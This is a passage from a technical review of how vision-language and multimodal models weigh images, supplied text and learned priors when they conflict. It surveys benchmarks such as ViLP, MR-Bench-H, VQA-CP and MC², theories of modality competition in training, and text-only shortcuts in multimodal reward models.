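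*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses similar wordings to filter pictures. It keeps a recoloured picture only if the model gives the new colour when asked what colour the object is "here" and the normal colour when asked what colour it "usually" is. This confirms that the model can produce both answers, but it also removes every item on which the model followed the wrong source. The remaining items are therefore useful for studying what happens inside the model, but not for measuring how often overrides occur.

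*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) took a third approach with ViLP, a set of 300 questions with three images each. One image shows the answer that should be very likely from the question alone, and the other two show answers that should be very unlikely. For example, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck comes with pictures of a giraffe, an elephant and a camel. Luo and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-4o the questions without the images, and it got 92% of the expected answers and none of the unlikely ones.

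People also took the test and, when they had the images, got 98% of the unlikely answers right. GPT-4o, a leading model when the study appeared, got 66%. The human score indicates that the generated pictures were clear enough that their quality doesn't explain the model's errors.

Answer format can distort such scores. ViLP requires one-word answers, and Cambrian-1-8B scored 9% on questions with unlikely answers, largely because it did not follow that instruction 62% of the time. When Luo and colleagues read its longer answers and accepted the correct ones, the score rose to 48%. In counting tests on altered pictures, the image also conflicts with stored knowledge, and these tests need the same controls.

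### MR-Bench-H: misleading words and misleading faces

Wang and colleagues looked for conflicts in existing recordings of people speaking, instead of creating them, as researchers did in the tests above. Their dataset, MR-Bench-H, has 900 clips. In 620 of them, the words suggest the wrong sentiment, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal. In the other 280, the words suggest the right sentiment, but a facial expression or gesture is misleading.

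They started by searching seven datasets for clips in which one modality seemed to contradict the label. Two Chinese datasets already had separate human labels for the words, voice and face. For two English datasets, the researchers trained small single-modality models and used their predictions. A sarcasm dataset provided labels for both the emotion a speaker states and the one the speaker means. For the last two, they used a trained model's predictions from the text alone. This produced 2,040 candidates, including 186 control clips with no misleading cue.

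Four text-only language models then classified each clip's sentiment from its transcript. Clips with misleading words passed only if at least three models got the sentiment wrong, and clips with a misleading face passed only if at least three got it right. In total, 1,337 clips passed. The researchers had first tried screening with their own fusion model, but a stronger text-only model could solve 45% of the English clips that passed that screen.

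Finally, three annotators who did not know the labels judged each clip from the transcript, then from the muted video, then from the full clip. A clip with misleading words stayed in the benchmark only if most annotators chose the wrong sentiment from the transcript and the right one from the full clip, did not think the words alone decided the sentiment, and found the clip unambiguous. For a clip with a misleading face, the muted video had to mislead them instead. Agreement between the annotators was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike ViLP, MR-Bench-H has no meaningful human score, because it keeps only clips that most annotators got right.

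Wang and colleagues asked every model whether the speaker's overall sentiment was positive or negative, and gave each its standard input, such as video with a transcript. Among models with no training on the task, Qwen2-Audio-7B scored highest on the clips with misleading words, at 32.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It received the sound but no transcript. The same group of models scored between 90% and 99% on the clips with misleading faces.

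Three vision-language models also answered with and without the transcript (accuracy in %):

| Model | Misleading words, muted video | Misleading words, video and transcript | Misleading face, muted video | Misleading face, video and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.1 | 13.2 | 42.5 | 99.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.7 | 21.6 | 60.7 | 98.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 68.9 | 15.8 | 40.7 | 98.2 |

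The models followed the transcript even when its words were misleading. Adding it lowered accuracy by 46 to 53 points in those cases and raised accuracy by 38 to 58 points when the words were right.

Always answering "negative" would score 61.9% on the clips with misleading words, which makes the muted-video scores on those clips less impressive. The three models did not always answer "negative", though, because that would have scored 83.6% on the clips with misleading faces, where they scored 41% to 61%. They must have been getting some information from the video.

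These are all small open models, with at most about eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. The clips are also a selected set that text-only models do poorly on, and the scores don't measure how often such conflicts occur in ordinary speech.

### Why conflict accuracy is not enough

A high score on the clips with misleading words does not prove that a model uses the face or voice. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model that solved 34 of the 620 clips (5.5%). When they reversed its answers, 94.4% were correct, although the model had no access to the sound or video. Each clip has only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong one makes it right, and the screening had selected clips whose words mislead models of this kind. Qwen2.5-7B was itself one of the four models on the panel.

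On the clips with misleading faces, the reversed answers were right only 0.7% of the time. With the two sets weighted equally, the original answers average 52.4% and the reversed ones 47.6%, so neither following the words nor contradicting them is much better than guessing. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores, along with paired runs of the same model with and without an input.

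The paired runs matter because a model could score highly on both kinds of clip from the transcript alone. All 280 clips with misleading faces come from four of the seven datasets, while 510 of the 620 clips with misleading words come from the other three. Suppose a text-only model could recognise the dataset from the style of the transcript, and reversed its answers only for those three. At Qwen2.5-7B's error rates, it would score about 78% on the clips with misleading words and 99% on those with misleading faces.

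Training on the source datasets can give a model some of this advantage. Given only the text, a fusion model that Wang and colleagues trained on these datasets solved 44.0% of the clips with misleading words, compared with 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The fusion model's score with all inputs, 58.8%, is therefore not comparable with the scores of models that were not trained on the datasets.

### Checking the prior, the picture and the order

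A picture that surprises people may not contradict a particular model's prior. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, checked this item by item on examples from WHOOPS-AHA, ViLP and Visual CounterFact. They counted an item as a conflict for a model only if the model preferred the expected answer without the image. Of the 500 WHOOPS-AHA items, 391 to 425 met this criterion, depending on the model. On those items, the eleven open models preferred the answer shown in the picture 64% to 82% of the time.

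For three of the models, Vankadaru and DuTell also replaced each picture with a blank grey one. Nearly all the wins for the image disappeared, so they depended on what the picture showed, not just on its presence.

Tests that blur the picture also need to control for resizing, because many models shrink an image before processing it, which removes much of the blur. If a model reduces a photograph from 2,000 pixels across to 336, each new pixel spans about six old ones, and a blur two or three pixels wide almost vanishes. Vankadaru and DuTell estimated how strongly image clarity affected the choice between the picture and the prior. For three models with small fixed input sizes, the weight was close to zero (0.06, 0.07 and −0.01) when they degraded the full-size picture, but between 0.31 and 0.33 when they first resized the picture to the model's input size. Blurring only the full-size pictures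 would have wrongly suggested that clarity made no difference to these models.

The order of the sources can matter too, so *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* runs its items with the text first and with the image first, and reports how often the preferred source changes.

### Separating supplied text from stored knowledge

Each ViLP question can come with an introductory fact that supports the same answer as the model's prior. A caption reading "a red strawberry" would do the same for a picture of a blue strawberry. To separate the effects of the text and the prior, *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts ViLP so that the image, the supplied text and stored knowledge each support a different answer.

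In one item, the picture shows a drone with eight propellers, the question suggests that it has six, and a typical drone has four. The model must choose between four, six and eight. Eight counts as following the image, six as following the text, and four as relying on the prior. In a second version of the item, the picture shows six propellers and the question suggests eight. The 300 items, with two versions each, give 600 conflicts.

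Lu and colleagues count an item for a model only if the model passes two checks. The model must answer a question about what is typical as expected without seeing an image, and it must answer correctly when the image, the text and common knowledge all agree. Between 94% and 98% of the items passed both checks, depending on the model.

Reliance on the prior was more common than deference to the text in all 11 models, as these five illustrate (share of answers in %):

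| Model | Follows the image | Defers to the text | Relies on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9 | 6.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9 | 39.6 | 42.5 |

The design may overstate how often models rely on the prior. The check with agreeing sources uses an ordinary picture, so a model could pass it without looking at the picture. The check also doesn't show that the model can count eight propellers, and a model that can't may fall back on four. The test records this failure of perception as reliance on the prior.

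The prior's answer is also always option A, in the conflicts and in the two checks. A model that always chose A would pass both checks and appear to rely on its prior in every conflict. The strongest models don't do this, since they mostly follow the image, but a weaker tendency to choose A could partly explain why the other models choose the prior's answer most often. Rotating the three answers through the three positions would show whether it does.

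This objection applies less to the decline in deference to text among the larger Qwen3-VL models, from 39.6% to 6.5%. The text's answer is option B in one version of each item and option C in the other, so a fixed preference for either position would favour the image as often as the text.

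## The view that shortcuts come from data and joint training

According to the first of the four accounts, a network learns whichever cue predicts the answer most easily, and training then does little to teach it the others. Language has no special role in this account, because the network will favour words or pictures depending on which contain the easier cue.

### Language priors in visual question answering

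The problem first became well known in visual question answering, where a model answers a free-form question about a photograph. *VQA* (2015) introduced the dataset that most of the early work used. Its best model answered 57.8% of the questions correctly, and a version that received only the question answered 50.4%. People who guessed without seeing the photograph got 40.8%. People have far more common sense than a small network from 2015, so the question-only model probably beat them by learning statistics particular to this dataset.

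Those statistics were very uneven. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", a model could score 87% by always answering "yes". The question writers could see the photograph, so they seldom asked about a clock tower unless there was one.

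Goyal and colleagues tried to remove these patterns by pairing each question with a second photograph. They showed workers the question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model given only the question must then get at least one photograph of each pair wrong. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, is about twice the size of the first.

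The table gives the accuracy (in %) of a question-only model and of MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge. The balanced training set in the last column is about as large as the original.

| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 |

MCB lost about as much as the question-only model when the test changed, which suggests that much of its original score came from the question. Retraining on balanced data widened its lead over the question-only model from 12.8 to 14.6 points. The same architecture therefore gained slightly more from the photographs when the questions were less predictive of the answers.

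The balancing was also incomplete, because workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions. Sometimes this was because exceptions are rare. Few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow, for example, so some of the strongest priors remained.

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made a harder test by changing which answers were common between training and testing. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, so "What color is the…" with the answer "white" was one group and the same opening with "black" was another. They then put each group entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. The resulting datasets, VQA-CP v1 and v2 (for "changing priors"), contain the same kinds of photograph in both sets, but a model that learned to answer "white" in training will be tested on questions about black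 objects, such as dogs and plates.

Every model they tried lost a great deal of accuracy (in %):

| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 35.1 | 8.4 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 20.2 |
| SAN (picks out image regions) | 55.9 | 26.9 |
| MCB | 61.0 | 34.4 |

MCB's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 81.6% to 38.0%. A model that did not use the photographs and guessed at random would have scored about 50%, so MCB must have been following a pattern from training that was misleading in the test.

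However, the drop overstates how poorly the models processed images. Because whole groups moved together, the right answer to a test question almost never appeared with that type of question in training. If every training question that began "Is the person" had the answer "no", the model would have had to learn from other types of question when a photograph makes the answer "yes". A model that used the prior only when a photograph was unclear, which is a sensible policy on ordinary data, would also lose points on VQA-CP.

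This limitation fits the account well because the intended rule and the easy one both matched the training examples, as they did when the stars and moons always appeared in the same corners.

### Why the second input gets less training

The datasets contained an easy cue, but that does not explain why a network with two inputs would neglect one when it would do better using both. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) derives an explanation from how such networks learn.

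Take a network that classifies video clips from their sound (a) and pictures (v). Each input has its own encoder, φ, which turns it into a list of features. A set of weights, W, turns the features into a score for each possible answer, and the network adds the two sets of scores and a constant, b:

f(x) = Wᵃ φᵃ(xᵃ) + Wᵛ φᵛ(xᵛ) + b

A standard function, softmax, converts the total scores into probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer. To find out how to change the score of the right answer, f_y, the training procedure takes the derivative:

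∂L/∂f_y = p − 1

The size of this error signal is 1 − p, which is how far the network is from certainty. Both halves of the network receive it. The change to the picture weights Wᵛ is proportional to the error times the picture's features, and the change to the picture encoder is proportional to the product of the error, Wᵛ and the encoder's derivatives. The sound affects the training of the picture side only through p.

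Suppose p starts at 0.5, so the error is 0.5. The sound is easy to learn from, and the sound side soon raises p to 0.95. The error is now 0.05, so the picture side gets a signal ten times smaller for this clip, even though it may have learned nothing yet. The signal shrinks because the network is already nearly right without the pictures, which are as informative as before.

The signal shrinks but doesn't vanish, and much of what remains comes from the clips on which the easy cue fails. In the earlier example of 100 clips, the words matched the label in 95 and were misleading in five. Suppose the face is right in all 100, and the model starts by giving each answer a probability of 0.5, so that its errors add up to 50. A model that uses only the words does best by giving the answer they suggest a probability of 0.95. Its error is then 0.05 on each of the 95 clips and 0.95 on each of the other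 five, which adds up to 4.75 for each group. The signal for learning the face has dropped from 50 to 9.5, and half of what remains comes from the five misleading clips.

If someone had removed those five clips as mislabelled, a model could have reduced the error towards zero from the words alone. A large enough network can also do this with the clips left in, by memorising the five transcripts.

Peng and colleagues tested for the predicted damage in a network trained jointly on the pictures and sound of VGGSound, a collection of videos in 309 classes of sound. They froze the network's two encoders and trained a new classifier on each. Each encoder did worse than one trained alone on the same input, and the gap was larger for the picture encoder. The joint network still did better than either single-input network, so adding a second input can improve performance even when the network learns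 poorly from both.

### When two inputs do worse than one

Adding a second input can make a network less accurate. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in the Kinetics video collection. A network that received only the video frames scored 72.6%. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves, lowered it to 70.0%. All four combinations they tried scored lower than the best of their inputs did alone.

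A joint network could always match the single-input one by setting the weights for the other inputs to zero, so training failed to find a better solution that was available. The joint networks usually had higher accuracy on the training videos but lower accuracy on new ones, a sign of overfitting, or learning details that do not carry over. Wang, Tran and Feiszli found that the sound network overfitted most and the frame network least, and they argue that no single training schedule suits both. Joint training can therefore give poor results without the problem Peng and colleagues describe, in which one input deprives another of its error signal.

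Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) make the claim most directly in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*. Their "greedy learner hypothesis" is that a multimodal network comes to rely on the input it can learn from fastest and does not go on to learn from the others.

Their networks have one branch for each input, and the branches exchange information at several layers. To measure how much a branch depends on what it receives from the other, Wu and colleagues replaced the incoming information with its average over the training set. The conditional utilisation rate is the resulting fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy:

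u(m₁ | m₀) = [A(f₀) − A(f₀′)] / A(f₀)

A(f₀) is the accuracy of the branch for input m₀ with information from m₁, and A(f₀′) is its accuracy without it. In a network that recognises hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without colour information. The network had learned to recognise gestures almost entirely from depth.

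Each branch in this design has its own loss, so the shared error signal cannot be the whole explanation. The colour branch could lower its loss by learning from colour or, more quickly, by using what the depth branch had already learned.

To separate the effect of the data from chance, Wu and colleagues gave both branches the same input and trained many networks from different random starting points. The difference between the two utilisation rates averaged about zero, with the networks spread evenly on either side. When the inputs differed, the average shifted towards one of them by about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the dataset. A consistent preference therefore depends on a difference between the inputs.

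Accuracy can fall sharply when the easy cue stops working. In one of their tasks, each example pairs a grey picture of a handwritten digit with a coloured one, and the colour nearly determines the digit in training but not in the test. A network trained on the grey pictures alone scored 99%, while one trained on both scored 45%. On two tasks without such a misleading cue, the joint networks slightly outperformed the best single-input ones, so greedy learning can be present without any loss of accuracy on an ordinary test.

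Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that a simplified network trained jointly on several inputs learns only some of them well. The network has a one-layer encoder for each input and adds the encoders' outputs. In their artificial data, each class has a characteristic feature in each input, but in a small share of examples that feature is too weak to identify the class from that input alone. A network trained on a single input learns its features well. The joint network fails on examples where the feature it learned is weak and the feature it neglected would have given the answer.

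In this proof, the network favours the input whose features happen to match the encoder's random starting weights more closely. Wu and colleagues attribute the outcome to how fast each input can be learned. The two explanations are compatible, since a lucky start is one way to learn faster, but they predict different results when the same network is retrained. The favoured input should change often if chance decides it, but rarely if the data do.

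Huang and colleagues also found that the favoured input can vary by category within a network. They trained a network to sort products into categories from a picture and a text. When they tested only what it had learned from the pictures, its accuracy on some categories, such as "fabric", was zero, although a network trained only on pictures did fairly well on them. Other categories showed the same problem with text.

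### How long the single-modality phase lasts

If the second input still gets some signal, the network should eventually learn to use it with enough training. In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) calculated how long this takes for linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Despite this limit, linear networks learn in stages, as more complex networks often do, and the stages are simple enough to calculate.

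When a linear network joins its inputs only at the last layer, it first learns one of them (A), then makes almost no progress for a while, and then learns the other (B). Let t_A and t_B be the times at which it has half learned each. For a network that starts with small random weights, the ratio is approximately

t_B / t_A = 1 + (‖Σ_yA‖ − ‖Σ_yB‖) / ‖Σ_yB − Σ_yA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖

Σ_yA and Σ_yB are the covariances of inputs A and B with the correct answer, Σ_A is the covariance of A with itself, and Σ_AB is the covariance of A with B. The numerator measures how much more strongly A covaries with the answer than B does. The denominator measures how much B still covaries with the answer after the network has used A to explain as much of the answer as it can.

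For example, if each input is a single number, the right answer is their sum, and the standard deviations of A and B are 2 and 1, the formula gives a ratio of 4 when the inputs are uncorrelated. The ratio rises to 5 with a correlation of 0.5 and to about 17 with a correlation of 0.9. With perfect correlation, the network never learns to use B, and A alone is enough to predict the answer. Words and face mostly agree in ordinary recordings, so these recordings have the kind of correlation that prolongs reliance on one input.

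The network can also learn the less useful input first, simply because that input's values vary more. Zhang, Latham and Saxe call this a "superficial modality preference". Suppose that A has a standard deviation of 3 and a weight of 0.2 in the answer, while B has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. Their covariances with the answer are 1.8 and 1, so the network learns A first, although A accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the answer.

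The delay between learning A and learning B also depends on the layer where the network combines the inputs. Linear networks that combine them in the first layer learn both at almost the same time. Combining them later lengthens the delay because fewer layers are shared. Learning A strengthens the shared layers, which then help the network learn B, but each input's private layers must be trained on that input alone.

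Zhang, Latham and Saxe checked this on ordinary nonlinear networks with five layers. Each network received two pictures of a handwritten digit, one of which could be corrupted by noise, and it learned faster from the input that was corrupted less often. Learning from the other input took 1.3 times as long when the network combined the two in its first layer, and 6.4 times as long when it combined them in the fifth. In convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the ratio rose from 1.04 to 2.5.

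The amount of training data determines whether the bias becomes permanent. With 700 training examples and two inputs of 50 numbers each, the linear network that joined its inputs late eventually learned both, and the delay did no lasting harm. With 70 examples, it began to overfit the first input before it had learned the second. Stopping training when error on new data was lowest, as is common practice, left a network that used only the first input. With longer training, the network also learned the second input, but by then it had overfitted the first and could perform worse than a network with only one input.

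Joining the inputs early is sometimes worse than joining them late. In a task where one input had a simple linear relation to the answer and the other required an exclusive-or, two-layer networks that joined the inputs at the end always succeeded, while those that joined them at the start sometimes never learned to use the second input.

### The objection from pretraining

Most of these experiments use small networks whose halves train together from random weights. A typical vision-language model instead starts from a pretrained language model and a pretrained image encoder, so results about which half outcompetes the other may not apply. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude systems with pretrained encoders from their proof.

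The design of the models also differs from the theory, because visual tokens and words share every layer of the language model. By Zhang, Latham and Saxe's reasoning, this sharing should shorten the delay before the model learns to use the second input. But their formula assumes small random weights, and a trained language model's weights are neither small nor random, so the formula can't reliably predict whether the delay will be shorter or longer.

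The older experiments had mixed results with pretraining. In the Kinetics experiment, the joint network still did worse than the frame-only one after pretraining. When Wu and colleagues repeated their gesture experiment with networks pretrained on Kinetics, the joint network beat the best single-input network by about four points, compared with two points when trained from scratch.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See-Saw Modality Balance*, tested a case closer to current practice. They froze a pretrained text encoder (BERT) and a pretrained image encoder (ViT) and trained only the small layers that connect them to the answer. Despite the pretraining, the loss for one input fell faster than the loss for the other, and the faster input varied with the data. It was the image on a dataset of food photographs with text and the text on a dataset of hateful memes, and in both cases the trained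 model relied more on that input. On a third dataset, of films, the gap between the losses closed during training and the model used both inputs about equally.

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added a meaningless identifier to each training image and the same identifier to its captions, then further trained CLIP, a pretrained image-caption model, on these pairs. CLIP learned mainly to match the identifiers and captured less of the other information the images and captions shared. The experiment shows that a large pretrained model will learn an easier cue when new training data offer one. It doesn't test whether the model favours one input over the other, because the identifiers appear in both.

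The formula for the error signal also doesn't require both inputs to start training together. A language model also trains on cross-entropy loss, and its error for each word is 1 minus the probability it gave that word. If the preceding text already makes "yellow" 95% likely as the colour of a banana, the image side receives an error of only 0.05 for that word from the start of training. Starting with a fully trained language model would then be an extreme case of the head start that Peng and colleagues describe. The image side would learn mostly from words that the text cannot predict, such as the objects named in a caption. This is an inference from the formula rather than a measurement, and it implies that the outcome depends on how much of the training text can be predicted only from the image.

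### Reward models that learn from the text alone

The best evidence from a model with billions of parameters concerns reward models, which score other models' answers. A reward model is trained on pairs of answers in which people or an AI system have marked the better one. Developers use its scores to choose among answers or to train the model that wrote them. A multimodal reward model should score an answer about a picture partly by comparing the answer with the picture.

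Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built such models from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with about eight billion parameters, using three existing preference datasets. The models chose the better answer 91.4% of the time on average when the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, but only 68.1% of the time when they came from one of the other two. Guessing would give 50%.

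Pictures contributed little to the higher figure. Removing them from training, testing or both lowered it by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. On one dataset, POVID, a model could pick the better answer at least 98.8% of the time without pictures. The worse answers in POVID are good answers with false details inserted. These details often have little to do with the question, so a model can learn to recognise them as out of place without checking them against the picture. The standard model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID and as little as 47.8% elsewhere.

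Answer length is another possible cue. The better answer was the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in the RLHF-V dataset but only 31.5% in POVID, so a length rule learned from one would usually give the wrong answer on the other. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test pairs, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy, so they must have been using other patterns as well.

Li and colleagues tested whether the full models followed the same patterns when they had the pictures. They trained a text-only model on each dataset and used it to split the pairs from the other datasets into those it got right and those it got wrong. The full model's accuracy was, on average, 39.5 points lower on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of this gap would appear even without a shortcut, because pairs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. But the gap ranged from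 14.2 to 57.5 points, and the larger gaps are hard to explain by general difficulty.

These errors can affect the answers that users receive. Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. With a reward model trained on RLHF-V, the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, fell from 43.4 without selection to 39.9. With one trained on VLFeedback, it rose to 49.0, the largest gain of the three datasets. VLFeedback also produced the reward models that transferred best to other data, so the choice of training data changed both how much the reward models relied on text and how that reliance affected the answers.

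*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains a small scoring component on top of a frozen model, found that higher accuracy on preference benchmarks did not always lead to better choices among a model's answers. It warns that relying on benchmark accuracy can hide shortcuts, such as a bias related to answer length.

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) studies models that take in sound, images and text. Further training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, increased the effect of the images about twice as much as the effect of the sound. One attempted remedy used another model to judge the descriptions of sounds and images separately, and gave the two scores equal weight. The judge awarded the score for images roughly three times as often as the score for sounds, so the reward still favoured visual descriptions.

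A stricter reward would have required the answer to change when the relevant input was swapped and to stay the same when the other input was swapped. No response would have earned this reward, because once the model had written its response, its final answer depended far more on that text than on the sound or pictures. Reinforcement learning needs some responses to score higher than others, so the reward would have taught the model nothing, and the researchers dropped the idea before training.

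The reward-model results show that shortcuts of this kind are not limited to small networks, but they don't show whether the data or the language model is responsible. The preference datasets put the easy cue in the text, and InternVL2-8B already had a trained language model, so both explanations predict reliance on text. In the experiment by Kwon and colleagues with food photographs, the model came to rely on the image, which fits the data explanation but not the language-model one. But that model used a text encoder and a small classifier, and had no language model to write its answers. A better test would be to train a full vision-language model on data in which the picture is the easy cue and the text is the difficult one. If the data are responsible, the model should come to neglect the text.

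## The view that language dominates

According to the second account, multimodal models favor text because their language model was trained before it was combined with the vision component. If the combined model still tends to answer from text, it should follow the text over the picture on many kinds of task, including those where the picture is the better evidence.

The account blames the language model for reliance on both supplied text and the prior, but most of the experiments test only supplied text.

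### Why training on text might matter

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, give a formal argument for the account. Suppose a developer trains a model on a pool of N text-only examples and M multimodal ones. Under their assumptions, the model's expected error on new multimodal data has an upper limit of roughly

ε_mul + [N / (N + M)] ε_cross + a term that shrinks as N + M grows

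ε_mul is the lowest error the model could reach on multimodal data. ε_cross is the largest possible gap between its error on multimodal data and its error on text. The limit for text-only data has the same form, but with M / (N + M) in front of ε_cross. If there are nine text examples for every multimodal one, the multimodal limit includes 90% of ε_cross and the text limit only 10%.

Deng and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may lead models to favour text. However, we can't infer from an upper limit on error which source a model will follow when a picture and a passage disagree. The theorem also assumes that training mixes all the data together, but most developers train in stages.

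Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, measured the effect of the prior more directly. They gave models a picture and a caption with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In the picture, the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball. The researchers first showed each model the caption alone, and compared the probability of its preferred word, ŵ, with that of the right word, w:

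prior strength = P(ŵ | caption) / [P(ŵ | caption) + P(w | caption)]

If the caption alone makes "volleyball" 60% likely and "soccer" 20% likely, the prior strength is 0.75. All five models tested gave fewer correct answers with the picture when the prior was stronger. Part of this link may be trivial, because prior strength is lowest when the caption alone already produces the right word, which makes those items easy.

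Fang and colleagues also asked simpler yes-or-no questions about the same pictures. On items where Gemma 3 4B gave a wrong word from the caption and kept it after seeing the picture, it correctly confirmed 93% of the time that the right activity (here, soccer) was in the picture. It correctly denied that the wrong activity (here, volleyball) was in the picture only 16% of the time, compared with 60% on items where the model corrected its first answer after seeing the picture. Fang and colleagues conclude that the prior can override evidence the model has recognised. A tendency to answer "yes" could explain some of the gap between the 93% and the 16%, since "yes" was the right answer to the first kind of question and "no" to the second.

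### "Blind faith in text"

In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues tested ten models on 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and screenshots of web pages. For the first three types, GPT-4o wrote a description that supported the right answer and a similar one that supported a wrong answer. For a photograph of a pizza with green pepper, the misleading description mentioned broccoli. A third version of each question came with an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

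The researchers calculated the text-following ratio on questions where a model's image-only and text-only answers differed. These are some of the results for everyday photographs (in %):

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy with misleading text | Text-following ratio, misleading text | Text-following ratio, correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 69.0 |
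| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 89.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 13.2 |

A high ratio with correct text is usually good, because when a model's image-only answer differs from a correct description, in most cases the model has misread the photograph. The phrase "blind faith" fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B best, since that model followed correct and misleading descriptions equally often. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet were much more selective.

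The ratio for Qwen2-VL-7B looks too low for a model that lost 35 points of accuracy. Deng and colleagues compared answers by exact match, so they may have missed answers that followed the text but worded it differently. The misleading text may also have led the model to wrong answers that the text itself didn't give.

The unrelated Wikipedia passages had little effect on the models' answers to questions about photographs, with ratios between 1% and 14%. The models therefore follow text that seems to answer the question rather than any text they are given.

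The ratios also varied with the task. With misleading text, Claude Sonnet's ratio was 3% on documents and 29% on mathematical figures, and GPT-4o's was 18% and 49%. From the image alone, both models answered at least 85% of the document questions correctly but fewer than 60% of the mathematical ones, so they relied more on text where they were worse at using the image. When Deng and colleagues grouped answers by how confident a model was in each source alone, models tended to follow the text when they were confident in it and unsure about the image, and to follow the image when they were confident in it and unsure about the text. Weighing sources by their reliability would produce this pattern, but a fixed preference for text would not.

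The web-page test shows how this could matter for security. Models had to use a phishing page's screenshot and code to identify the brand it was imitating. When the researchers added an invented brand name to the code, Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet stayed at about 90%.

Deng and colleagues also changed the order of the inputs for one model, Phi3.5. Putting the text before the image increased text-following, whether the text was correct, misleading or unrelated. They suggest that Phi3.5 inherited a bias towards certain positions from its language model. If so, its apparent preference for text is partly a preference for whatever comes first.

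### Most models favour text on MC²

The MC² benchmark covers more models and controls better for cases where a model fails to read a source. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that 14 of the 20 open models they tested clearly favoured the text, while the other six, all from the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families, clearly favoured the image. GPT-4o mini also favoured the image.

"Clear" is generous for some of these. InternVL3-14B had a text-following ratio of 45%, close to an even split. Other models had strong preferences, and within each family the larger model followed the text less:

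| Family | Smaller model | Text-following ratio (%) | Larger model | Text-following ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7B | 92 | 34B | 75 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7B | 74 | 72B | 70 |
| InternVL3 | 9B | 59 | 78B | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B | 40 | 72B | 21 |

According to Zhang, Ma and colleagues, all the models they evaluated share the usual three-part design. This design alone therefore can't explain why Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text 84% of the time and its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 40%. The researchers attribute such differences to training data and model size. They support this with their finding that further training on conflicting examples could shift a model's preference in either direction.

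The averages combine tasks with very different results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text on 79% of questions about people's feelings but only 15% of questions about objects. GPT-4o mini followed it on 73% of questions about positions but only 3% of questions about sports.

The test format also matters. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio of 84% on MC² is far above the 29% that Deng and colleagues found with misleading text, although both tests used everyday photographs. MC² offers two options and gives no warning about errors, while Deng and colleagues' test gave a warning and let the model answer in its own words. A ratio from one test therefore poorly predicts how often the same model would follow text elsewhere.

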